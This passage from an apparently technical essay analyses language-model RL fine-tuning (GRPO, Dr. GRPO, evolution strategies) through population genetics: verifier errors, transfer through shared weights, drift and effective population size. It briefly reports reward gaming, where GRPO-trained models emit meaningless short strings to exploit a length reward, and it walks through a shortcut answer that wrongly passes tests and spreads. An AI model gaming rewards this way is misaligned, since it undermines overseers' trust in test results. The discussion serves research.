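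Without that division, the method is almost identical to the older leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), which compares each rollout with the average of the other G − 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that RLOO's advantages are exactly G/(G − 1) times those of Dr. GRPO. This factor corrects a small error in Dr. GRPO, where each rollout counts towards its own baseline and so partly cancels its own advantage. Gong and colleagues calculate that this error shrinks the average gradient to (G − 1)/G of its true value. The shrinkage is the same for every prompt, so a slightly larger step size makes up for it.

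The first defence of dividing by the standard deviation is that it adjusts the step size for each prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that a prompt's reward variance indicates its curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the policy moves. Large steps are risky where curvature is high. Dividing by the standard deviation shortens the steps on prompts of medium difficulty, where the variance is greatest, and lengthens them on easy and hard ones. The paper proves that this converges faster than unnormalised REINFORCE, provided that curvature differs between prompts and updates for one prompt do not interfere too much with others.

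The condition on interference is hard for a language model to meet, because all its prompts share the same weights. The paper offers a variant without this condition, which samples each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards. Easy and hard prompts then appear less often but have more influence when they do, and the two effects roughly offset each other.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) agrees with Dr. GRPO about the weights but describes the difficulty bias as "not an accidental side effect", since it is the slope of 2 arcsin √p. Someone who wants to maximise that function should keep the bias. The variance of a sampled pass rate is proportional to p(1 − p), but after the pass rate is transformed to 2 arcsin √p, the variance is about equal at all levels. For the same reason, Wright–Fisher drift has nearly the same size at every frequency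 on this scale. This is a reason to find the function natural, but it does not show that models trained on it become more useful.

Some direct evidence supports removing the division by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to state its confidence honestly. Removing the division raised the model's score on this by an average of 0.06 across tasks. That is a sizeable gain on a measure where rival methods scored about 0.67, but it comes from one model and a task unlike solving mathematics problems.

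For pass-or-fail rewards and small groups, the disputed effect may be small. In a group of eight with both passes and failures, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the centred rewards by between 2 and 3.02. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* measured an average factor of 2.84 for the hardest prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. The same prompts differed more in how often they formed a usable group, by a factor of about 2.5.

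The case for removing the division is stronger when rewards are graded. If a reward model scored seven answers at 0.500 and the eighth at 0.501, GRPO would give them the same advantages as seven wrong answers and one right one. Much of the variation in such a group may be measurement error, which in breeding terms means low heritability, yet GRPO selects just as strictly as when heritability is high. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, an option in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this. Every prompt then has the same divisor, so trivial differences in reward produce trivial advantages.

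### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far we have treated every passing rollout as correct, but real verifiers make errors in both directions. Unit tests may miss a bug, and an answer checker may reject a correct result because of its format. Rad and colleagues work out when correct answers spread under GRPO despite such errors.

Let c be the share of rollouts that are truly correct. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the verifier passes a correct rollout, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it passes a wrong one. The difference between them is called Youden's index:

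J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. A correct rollout has an average reward of TPR and a wrong one has an average reward of FPR, so the gap between their average advantages is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. In the simplest model, where one logit decides between correct and wrong, the share of correct rollouts changes at the rate

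dc/dt = η (J/σ) [c(1 − c)]²

The replicator equation would have c(1 − c) without the square, because it lacks the ordinary gradient's extra factor. With a perfect verifier, σ is √(c(1 − c)), so the right-hand side becomes η[c(1 − c)]^(3/2) and progress is fastest when half the rollouts are correct.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so correct answers spread if J is positive, meaning the verifier passes them more often than wrong ones, and die out if J is negative. If J is zero, only drift changes their share. The same threshold applies to the other normalisations, because the covariance between reward and correctness is J c(1 − c), and the sign of that covariance determines whether a trait increases in the Price equation.

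Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate". For example, if both error rates are 25%, J is 0.5. Learning at c = 0.5 is then half as fast as with a perfect verifier, but the share of correct answers still approaches 100%.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and groups of eight answers, with no penalty for diverging from the reference model. They checked each program with unit tests, then randomly flipped some of the results to set the error rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

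| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of change agrees with the theory at every value of J. The model still learned even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs. The experiment does not test the claim about fate, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped. They may have been learning more slowly or approaching a lower maximum performance, and Rad and colleagues do not settle which.

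The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than expected from the equation, because the signal was only a third as strong as at J = 0.3 yet changed accuracy far more. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written answers over the length limit. The training program gave those answers a reward of zero even if the reasoning up to that point was sound, which could have pushed J further below zero.

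False positives did more harm than false negatives at J = 0.3, but the paper's explanation implies the opposite. The explanation concerns the late stage of training, when nearly all answers are correct. In the paper's equations, false negatives are more harmful at that stage, because the remaining errors shrink as 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

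The theory does predict the observed order at the model's actual accuracy. With about 13% of answers correct, a verifier that makes only false-negative errors passes about 4% of rollouts, so σ is 0.19. One that makes only false-positive errors passes about 74%, so σ is 0.44. Learning speed is proportional to J/σ, and J is the same for both, so learning should be about 2.3 times faster with false negatives. For groups of eight, the finite-sample slope formula reduces this advantage to about 1.25 times, because so many groups have no passing rollout.

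The most questionable assumption is that the verifier's errors are random. In the experiment, every wrong program had the same chance of passing, so the model had nothing to gain from learning one kind of mistake over another. A real test suite tends to miss the same bug every time. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are correct, 15% use a shortcut that is wrong but always passes, and 80% always fail. The verifier passes every correct answer and 15 of every 95 wrong ones, so J is 0.84, higher than in any of the noisy runs.

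Correct answers and the shortcut always get a reward of 1, so selection doesn't change their relative frequency. Under the replicator equation, they keep their starting ratio of 1 to 3 while everything else disappears, and the model ends up correct 25% of the time. By then every remaining wrong answer passes, so the false-positive rate has risen to 100% and J has fallen to zero. The ordinary gradient would do worse, since it increases the share of the more common of two equally rewarded types. A high J at the start of training therefore guarantees little about the final model unless the verifier's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers.

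## Inheritance through shared weights

Sampled answers do not reproduce, so a reward can affect later answers only by changing the model's weights. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, rewarding one answer can even change the probability of answers that were never sampled in training. This effect has no close counterpart in breeding, and it bears on whether training can give a model new abilities.

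### One rewarded answer

Suppose the prompt is to find the roots of an equation. Seven of eight rollouts give a wrong answer, and the eighth passes because it checks its roots by substituting them back into the equation. GRPO assigns that rollout an advantage of 2.65, and the optimiser raises the log-probability of its tokens.

To see what else changes, write g(y|x) for the gradient of the log-probability of answer y to prompt x. This is a list with one number for each weight in the network, showing how fast the log-probability rises as that weight increases. A plain gradient step on answer y with advantage A moves the weights by ηA g(y|x), where η is the step size. If the step is small, the log-probability of any answer y′ to any prompt x′ changes by about

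ηA × g(y|x) · g(y′|x′)

The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the products. For the rewarded answer itself, the total is a sum of squares, so its probability rises. An answer that checks the roots in different words probably depends on many of the same weights in the same way, so its probability rises too.

To see how training on one prompt affects others, suppose the logit for checking the roots is the sum of a weight shared by all prompts and a weight specific to each prompt. Both weights have the same effect on the logit, so the update moves them equally. If the logit rises by 1 on the training prompt, it rises by 0.5 on every other prompt through the shared weight. The probability of checking then rises from 20% to 40% on the training prompt. On another prompt, for which the program has sampled no answers, it rises from 1% to 1.6%, even if checking is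 a waste of time there.

Real training also changes answers to other prompts. When Rad and colleagues trained their coding model with a perfect verifier, it gained eight percentage points on validation problems, although the program rewarded only answers to training problems. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and tested them on other tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 67.3% to 72.1% on CSQA, a set of commonsense questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 27.6% to 25.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

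### The two terms of the Price equation

The simple Price equation used so far assumes that offspring have exactly their parents' traits. The full equation adds a term for the difference:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's trait, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average number of offspring, and Δz is the average trait of its offspring minus its own. E is the average over all parents. The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of transmission, which is negative when offspring have lower trait values than their parents, as the calves of selected cattle do.

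Researchers can't measure Δz for a single rollout, because no later rollout descends from that one in particular. But they can measure the whole transmission term by subtracting the average of the selected rollouts from the average of the new policy. In the earlier partial round of rejection sampling, where heritability was 0.2, selection raised the pass rate by 90 percentage points and transmission lowered it by 72.

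Heritability is harder to define for GRPO. Advantages can be negative, so there is no group of selected parents, and a researcher has to choose a measure of fitness. One option is the exp(ηA) of the replicator step. With that choice, in the earlier example with three answer types, selection adds 12.4 points and transmission removes 7.6, which gives a heritability of 0.39. A different measure of fitness would give a different heritability, so values for different training methods are not directly comparable.

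Selection acts only on prompts in the training set, so all of the change on other prompts comes from transmission. This includes both the coding model's eight-point gain and the loss of accuracy on questions labelled B in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues. In a herd, imperfect transmission usually reduces the breeder's gain, but in a network it can also produce gains where there was no selection. Developers normally test models on problems they did not train on, so benchmark scores depend heavily on transmission.

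### What plays the part of mutation

Only mutation can introduce a missing type into a Wright–Fisher population. Random token sampling in fine-tuning only determines which of the policy's possible answers appear in a batch, so it is not equivalent to mutation despite the resemblance. Sampling may turn up a rare answer, but the policy could already produce it.

Generalisation from other prompts is closer to mutation because it changes the frequencies themselves. Suppose a hard problem requires two unusual steps, and the model takes each one independently 1% of the time. The pass rate is then 1 in 10,000, and 100 training steps with groups of 16 would have only a 15% chance of including a correct answer. Suppose other prompts require just one of the steps, and training on them raises the frequency of each step to 50%. If this increase carries over fully to the hard problem, its pass rate becomes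 25%, even if the model has never produced a correct answer to it during training.

Biologists might call this recombination, since it joins parts that succeeded separately. Generalisation also favours steps that earned rewards on other prompts, whereas mutations arise whether or not they would be useful.

### Whether training can create new abilities

Rad and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning cannot create new answer types, because in their equations a type with a frequency of exactly zero stays at zero. They call this an absorbing state and conclude that training can reweight the reasoning a model already has but cannot reliably extend it.

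The mathematics is correct, but softmax gives every token, and therefore every finite answer, a positive probability. Exact zeros can occur if the sampling program cuts off improbable tokens. The practical question is whether training can raise the probability of answers too rare to appear in any sample. The equations rule this out because they model each prompt separately, which leaves out the kind of transfer in the two-step example.

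Experiments on this question usually measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct, averaged over problems. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, cited by Rad and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning mainly improves pass@1, while pass@k at large k can fall below where it was before training. When this happens, the original model solves more of the problems than the trained one if both are given enough attempts.

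Selection can discard rare kinds of correct answer, but that alone does not lower pass@k. For a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises whenever the pass rate p rises, however few kinds of correct answer remain. If average pass@k falls, the pass rate must have fallen on some problems. For example, suppose training takes one problem from 50% to 90% and another from 5% to 1%. Average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 45.5%, while average pass@32 falls from 90% to 64%. Drift could cause the fall on training problems, if the groups happen to miss the rare correct answers, but on test problems the fall has to come through the shared weights.

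Longer and broader training may give a different result. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on tasks including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. They report that it solved some problems on which the original model failed at every attempt. This is evidence of a large improvement, but it does not show that the original pass rate was zero. A model with a 1% pass rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time, so a large set of problems will probably include some that the original model could solve but never did in testing.

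Ba and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. After two passes through GSM8K, GRPO lowered both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons across three models and six tasks. Two of the tasks are multiple-choice, so a model can cover most of the options by guessing 32 times. Without those tasks, both measures fell in 10 of 12 comparisons.

On DeepScaleR, a harder set of mathematics problems, GRPO raised the average pass@32 over four benchmarks from 77.4% to 78.0%. But this rise depends on one extra problem solved on AIME 2025, which has only 30. On MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, pass@32 fell from 98.0% to 96.8%.

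The disagreement is partly about what counts as a "new" ability. If an ability is new only when its initial probability was exactly zero, no amount of failed sampling can show that a model has gained one. If a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4 also counts, the theory allows new abilities when prompts share weights. It also allows unwanted behaviours that were initially rare to become common in the same way. There is fairly good evidence that short training on easy problems reduces coverage, but more limited evidence that longer and broader training reverses the loss.

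### Evolution strategies: a population of models

In evolution strategies (ES), the individuals do have something of their own to pass on. The population consists of copies of the model with slightly different weights. One training step runs as follows:

1. The program makes N copies of the model and adds small, normally distributed random noise to every weight in each copy.
2. Each copy answers the same batch of prompts, and its average reward is its score.
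3. The program subtracts the mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does within a group.
4. It updates the original weights using the average of the noise patterns, each multiplied by its standardised score.

With ε_n for the noise in copy n, Z_n for its standardised score and α for the learning rate, the update is

new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) Σ Z_n ε_n

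The noise resembles mutation much more closely than token sampling does, because it is random with respect to reward and changes something heritable. However, no copy survives the step, since the program merges them all into a single parent. Selection also acts on whole models, so a copy that gets better at algebra and equally worse at geometry has no advantage. GRPO would compare the algebra answers and the geometry answers separately.

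ES needs no gradients, which saves memory, but many researchers expected random noise to fail at searching billions of weights. Earlier work used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) needed only 30 copies for models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Each copy always chose the most probable token, so differences in reward between copies came from their weights.

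Evolution strategies (ES) beat the best reinforcement-learning result on all seven models tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The margins ranged from 0.9 to 16.7 percentage points. The largest was on Qwen-2.5-3B, which scored 10.0% before training, 43.8% with Dr. GRPO and 60.5% with ES. On MATH500, the methods performed about equally. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 53.0% before training, while three ES versions scored between 76.6% and 80.6% and three published reinforcement-learning versions between 78.0% and 80.6%.

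Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for short answers only. With little or no KL penalty, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, while those trained with ES did not, even without a penalty. They suggest that gaming the reward is less likely to succeed under ES because the same trick has to work across many slightly different sets of weights. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task with four runs per setting.

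*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, published in January 2026, is less favourable to ES. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues trained two small models on four tasks, with 200 examples per task. They used 30 copies for ES and 30 rollouts per prompt for GRPO, reasoning that both numbers set how many samples go into a noisy estimate of the update. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by about four points or less.

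The exception was Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO scored 37.6% and ES 15.2%. Qiu and colleagues had reported 14.9% for GRPO and 16.8% for ES with the same model. The ES scores are close, but the GRPO scores differ by more than a factor of two, so the disagreement over which method is better may have more to do with how well each team ran GRPO.

With the same number of samples, the method that uses rollouts gets more information than the one that uses copies. Each rollout provides a gradient, which shows how each weight affects the probability of the rollout's tokens, while each copy provides only one score for a noise pattern spread over billions of weights.

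More seriously, training with ES weakened an ability the model already had. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The ES model's weights had moved about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as the GRPO model's.

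Much of this movement is probably drift. Because the standardised scores have a mean square of 1, each step changes a weight that has no effect on reward by a random amount with a standard deviation of α/√N. Abdi and colleagues used α = 0.0005 and N = 30, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.00009. The total change grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 500 steps a typical such weight has moved by about 0.002. Under GRPO, about 95% of the weights changed by less than a millionth. A larger population reduces drift in ES, as it does in biology, because the variance of each random change is proportional to 1/N.

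Ba and colleagues argue that this drift need not cause forgetting. Their August 2026 comparison used 32 copies for ES and eight rollouts per prompt for GRPO, so that both needed about the same computation. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. But accuracy on the target task stayed broadly stable when they reset most of the changed weights, choosing those that had moved least, as expected if those weights had mostly drifted.

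The table below gives their average scores in percent. The first three models were trained on GSM8K and evaluated on six tasks. The last was trained on DeepScaleR and evaluated on four mathematics tests.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, ES | Pass@32 before | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
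| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO has the best pass@1 in every row, and ES has the best pass@32. Ba and colleagues conclude that ES improves both measures over the original model, but ES slightly lowered pass@1 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The multiple-choice tasks make the coverage results look better than they are. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 21.4% at pass@1, which is worse than guessing, and 94.4% at pass@32. With GPQA and CSQA excluded, ES still beat GRPO at pass@32 in 10 of 12 comparisons after GSM8K training and tied in one, but it beat the original model in only seven. ES therefore seems to avoid most of GRPO's loss of coverage without adding much to the original model's coverage.

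Ba and colleagues attribute the advantage to variety in the population. If two models have pass rates of 0% and 40%, one answer from each will include a correct answer 40% of the time, compared with 36% for two answers from a single model with a pass rate of 20%. However, training merges the population into one model, and their proof has to assume that enough of the benefit survives. They report that a second 2026 study of ES, which appears to be *Beyond the Best Guess*, also found higher pass@k with ES than with reinforcement learning.

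They attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw to overfitting on a small training set. That could well be right, since held-out performance remained mostly intact in their own experiments, but their main comparison did not include HellaSwag. They also warn that ES may preserve abilities unevenly across tasks and repeated updates.

Even 30 copies may be more than ES needs. In Ba and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, 16 copies did nearly as well as 64 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, though not for one with 0.5 billion. Cho and Han (2026) argue in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that standardising the scores can make very small populations fail unnecessarily. With two copies, the standardised scores are +1 and −1 unless the copies tie, so a lead of one correct answer counts as much as a lead of 50.

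### Whether gradient training resembles natural selection at all

Sceptics of the evolutionary comparison argue that gradient training and natural selection share little beyond local search with some randomness. The debate is partly about a proof by Oly Sourbut, cited in the essay *Genes did misalignment first*, that the two are equivalent under certain conditions. In the simplest version, a parent's genome is a list of continuous numbers. The parent has two offspring with small random mutations, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. As the mutations get smaller, the average step points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest, as a gradient step does.

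One objection is that the assumptions almost guarantee this result. If mutations are equally likely in every direction, only the gradient of fitness can give the average step a direction, so almost any method that tries nearby points and prefers the better ones would give the same result. The randomness in gradient training comes from the choice of examples, so two weights that affect the same examples tend to move together, whereas in Sourbut's simplest model, mutations in different parts of the genome are uncorrelated. A biological population can also split into species that evolve separately, while a single network follows one path.

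Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, bases another objection on inheritance, arguing that human evolution is a bad analogy for how AI systems gain capabilities. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but that learning is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation. Gradient training, by contrast, stores what the model learns directly in the weights that produce the next batch.

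Sourbut replies that the proof's simplifications were always explicit, and that both processes still move systematically uphill using noisy samples. That is a fair defence of a loose analogy, but the word "equivalent" suggests a stronger claim.

The replicator equation compares the frequencies of answers with those of biological types, and its derivation does not require mutations in the weights or a resemblance between a network and a genome. The objections are more serious for any account of inheritance, because geneticists can predict how often a parent passes a gene to its offspring, but population genetics has no comparable rule for predicting which other answers an update will make more likely.

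## How the number of samples sets effective population size

When several kinds of answer are equally correct, which ones a model keeps depends partly on chance. Chance has more influence when groups of rollouts are small or the optimiser's steps are large. In the simplest model, the effective population size is G/η², where G is the group size and η is the step size. Halving the step size therefore reduces the random drift in each update as much as quadrupling the group size.

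### How luck favours one correct answer over another

In the earlier prompt, a wrong answer type has a frequency of 0.6, a common correct type 0.3 and a rare correct type 0.1. If three of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, on average 2.25 will be of the common type and 0.75 of the rare type. The actual counts must be whole numbers, so one type always gets more than its share. GRPO gives every correct rollout in this group the same advantage, 1.29, so the over-represented type also gets more than its share of the reinforcement.

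The table shows every possible split, with a step size of 0.5. Each correct rollout adds 0.081 to the logit of its type in the ordinary gradient step, and directly to the type's frequency in the replicator step. The ratio of common to rare starts at 3 to 1.

| Copies of the rare type among the three | Chance | Common to rare, ordinary gradient step | Common to rare, replicator step |
|---|---|---|---|
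| 0 | 42% | 3.82 to 1 | 5.42 to 1 |
| 1 | 42% | 3.25 to 1 | 2.55 to 1 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.77 to 1 | 1.46 to 1 |
| 3 | 2% | 2.36 to 1 | 0.88 to 1 |

The replicator step is unbiased, since the common type still makes up exactly 75% of the correct answers when averaged over the four cases. But a single step can change the ratio enough to put the rare type ahead. The ordinary gradient step varies less but favours the common type. Here the average rise in the logarithm of the ratio happens to equal one standard deviation of its random variation. Over a long run the bias matters more, because it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

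A type that is missing from a group does not necessarily become rarer. In the first row, the ordinary gradient step leaves the rare type's logit unchanged, and the type's frequency rises from 10% to 10.5% because the wrong type loses probability. It becomes rarer only relative to the other correct type.

### The variance of a random change

Let p be the list of frequencies of all the answer types. If the program draws G independent rollouts, the frequencies in the group have mean p and covariance matrix

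(Diag(p) − ppᵀ)/G

where Diag(p) is a matrix with the frequencies on its diagonal. The entry for a single type is its variance, p_i(1 − p_i)/G, and the entry for two types is −p_i p_j/G, which is negative because a rollout of one type takes a place that the other could have had. This is the covariance of one Wright–Fisher generation with G individuals.

Rad and colleagues add noise of this form to their equation for GRPO:

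dp = (selection) dt + η√(ν/G) (Diag(p) − ppᵀ)^(1/2) dW

Here dW stands for independent random nudges with variance dt, and ν sets the overall strength of the noise. They argue that the size of the advantages changes this strength only by a moderate factor. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive

dp_i = F_i dt + √(η/B) (√p_i dW_i − p_i Σ_k √p_k dW_k)

where F_i is the effect of selection and B is the number of sampled answers. Their main text prints 1/√B in front of the noise, but the derivation in their appendix gives √(η/B). Their clock advances by η at each training step. Converted to steps, and with ν = 1 and B = G, both equations give a type with frequency x a random change with variance η²x(1 − x)/G per step.

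Both papers assume independent rollouts and a separate adjustable parameter for every type. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also assume that the noise is equally strong whatever rewards the answers get, which matters for GRPO. In their formal limit, η shrinks to zero while η/B stays fixed, so the batch size B would eventually fall below one answer. Their equation is therefore better read as an approximation for a small, fixed step.

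Rad and colleagues combine two kinds of update. They calculate the covariance of the gradient with respect to the logits. Converting changes in logits into changes in probabilities requires the matrix J(p), which they include in the selection term but omit from the noise term. Their noise term suits the replicator update, which changes frequencies directly. For an ordinary gradient step with two competing types at frequencies x and 1 − x, the variance is 4η²[x(1 − x)]³/G. This is a quarter of the Wright–Fisher value when x is 50% and about 3% when x is 10%, so rare types drift much less than their equation implies.

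### From variance to effective population size

Neither derivation goes on to an effective population size, but one follows by matching variances. Geneticists define the variance effective size as x(1 − x) divided by the variance of the change in x over one generation. Substituting η²x(1 − x)/G and counting a training step as a generation gives

N_e = G/η²

The formula is easiest to understand for an update that moves the policy a fraction η of the way towards the sample frequencies. If η is 1, the sample replaces the policy and N_e equals G, as in the Wright–Fisher model. If η is 0.1, the update passes on only a tenth of the sampling error to the policy, so the variance is a hundredth as large and N_e is 100G.

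The Moran model, another textbook model of drift, provides a check. At each step, one randomly chosen member of a population of N reproduces, and its offspring replaces another randomly chosen member. The variance of the change in x is 2x(1 − x)/N². Half comes from the random choice of parent and half from the random choice of which member dies. An update with η = 1/N and a single rollout has the same random choice of parent but no random deaths, and its variance is x(1 − x)/N², half of Moran's.

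Variety can be measured as the probability that two random answers are of different types. On average, drift reduces this probability by a fraction 1/N_e each generation. With full replacement, variety halves in about 5 generations when N is 8 and in about 44 when N is 64. With a step size of 0.1, the corresponding half-lives are about 550 and 4,400 training steps.

Smaller steps also slow selection, so a fair comparison holds the total amount of learning fixed. Over n steps, the total effect of selection depends on L = nη. The accumulated drift depends on nη²/G, which equals L²/(nG), where nG is the total number of rollouts for the prompt. For a fixed L, doubling the group size therefore has the same effect on drift as halving the step size, and both require twice as many rollouts.

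The η in these formulas measures how far the policy's frequencies move. It differs from the learning rate set in the training program because it also depends on the optimiser and on how the network's weights affect each answer. The values of η used here are only illustrative. In principle, a researcher could measure N_e directly by making many separate updates from the same saved model, each with a fresh group, and comparing the resulting frequencies.

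### Selection against drift

Whether a better answer type wins depends on N_e × s, where s is its proportional advantage per generation. If its average advantage is higher than its rival's by a gap a, then s is about ηa, and

N_e × s = (G/η²) × ηa = Ga/η

The geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula in 1962 for the probability that a type starting at frequency x eventually replaces its rivals. In a population with one copy of each gene per individual, it is

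fixation probability = (1 − e^(−2N_e s x)) / (1 − e^(−2N_e s))

When s approaches zero, this probability approaches x. The table gives its values for a step size of 0.1.

| Starting frequency | Gap in average advantage | Fixation probability, G = 8 | Fixation probability, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.01 | 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 55% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 69% | 99.8% |

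When a rare type is only as good as its rival, a larger group does not change its chance of winning and only delays the outcome. A larger group helps a great deal when the rare type is slightly better, for example because its method makes fewer arithmetic errors. With groups of eight, a type that starts out as common as its rival and has an advantage of 0.01 still loses 31% of the time.

Kimura's formula assumes small random changes. With G = 8 and η = 0.1, one rollout changes a frequency by about 1.25 percentage points, which is too large for the formula to apply to a type that starts at 0.1%. The formula also assumes that drift continues until one type is left, which does not happen under GRPO when the model has nearly solved a prompt.

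### How many rollouts contribute to an update

A simpler measure of effective population size is the number of rollouts in a group that contribute to the next generation. Best-of-n sampling keeps one, so a model trained to reproduce only that answer would have no variety left. Rejection sampling keeps all k correct rollouts, and an exact refit to them gives an effective size of k.

In GRPO, rollouts contribute with unequal weights, some of them negative. A standard way to count unequal contributions is to square the sum of the weights' sizes and divide by the sum of their squares. With the group-of-eight advantages given earlier, the general result is

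(Σ|A|)² / ΣA² = 4k(G − k)/G

This is 3.5 when one of eight rollouts is correct, 8 when four are, and 3.5 again when seven are.

The number of contributors is not an effective population size, because it ignores the step size and would be the same for a small update and a large one. It also includes wrong rollouts, although reducing the probability of a wrong answer does not favor one correct answer over another. For drift among the correct types, the variance of the random part of an update is proportional to k times the squared advantage of the correct rollouts, which equals G − k. In a group of eight, one success therefore causes seven times as much of this variance as seven successes, even though both cases have 3.5 contributors.

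### Why drift under GRPO slows down

Averaging G − k over all the groups that a program might draw, and leaving out those with no correct rollout, gives an effective size for the competition among correct types. For small replicator steps at a pass rate of p, it is

N_e = (G/η²) × p² / ((1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)))

With groups of eight, the factor multiplying G/η² is 0.02 at a pass rate of 10%, 0.5 at 50%, 8 at 90% and 98 at 99%. Drift among correct answers is therefore fastest early in training, when few answers are correct, and slows as the pass rate rises.

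Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict that GRPO will drift among correct answers until it "fixates on a corner or a small subset". This follows from their assumption that the strength of the noise doesn't depend on the rewards. With GRPO's actual weights, the total loss of variety among correct answers is limited. For a run with G = 8 and η = 0.05, combining the formula with the speed at which the replicator equation raises the pass rate gives a loss of about 0.5% if the pass rate starts at 50%, and about 9% if it starts at 10%.

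Hard prompts are more vulnerable. If the pass rate starts at 1%, the first success in a group of eight adds 0.0165 to the frequency of its type, which is more than the combined starting frequency of all correct types. The small-step formula no longer applies to a change this large, and whichever correct method the model happens to find first takes a majority of the correct answers. Biologists call this a founder effect, as when a few colonists settle an island and their descendants carry only the genes the colonists brought.

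The ordinary gradient makes founder effects much weaker, because a success multiplies the frequency of its type by a modest factor instead of adding a fixed amount. Its drawback is that it favours whichever type is already ahead.

### Whether GRPO is neutral or picks a winner

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that, apart from noise, GRPO leaves the relative proportions of different correct answers unchanged. Rad and colleagues conclude that the most common correct type at the start takes over. Both teams analyse GRPO and agree that it gives every correct answer in a group the same advantage.

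They disagree because they assume different kinds of update. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the advantage as each type's fitness in the replicator equation, where equal fitnesses preserve ratios. Rad and colleagues use the advantage to update the logits along the ordinary gradient, which adds the extra factor of frequency. Swapping the updates swaps the conclusions, as it should if this difference explains the whole disagreement. The table gives the growth rate of the log ratio of two correct types with frequencies p_a and p_b, using exact averages and an overall pass rate of p.

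| Method | Replicator update | Ordinary gradient update |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | η(p_a − p_b)√((1 − p)/p) |
| Rejection sampling, averaged over survivors | 0 | η(p_a − p_b)(1 − p)/p |

The same table casts doubt on another of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's conclusions, that GRPO is neutral while STaR lets one correct answer displace all the others. The difference in their theorem comes from how they modelled the two methods. For STaR they use a fitness of p_a/p, the type's share of the correct answers, which already includes its frequency, but for GRPO they use the advantage alone. If they had treated the methods alike, both would have been neutral or both would have favoured the common type.

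Rad and colleagues calculate that, under the ordinary gradient, a correct type's share of the correct answers grows only if it exceeds the sum of the squares of all the correct types' shares. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the threshold is 38%, so only the largest share grows. Among wrong types, the gradient reduces the most common mistakes fastest. This leaves the remaining mistakes more evenly spread, and the total share of wrong answers then falls more slowly.

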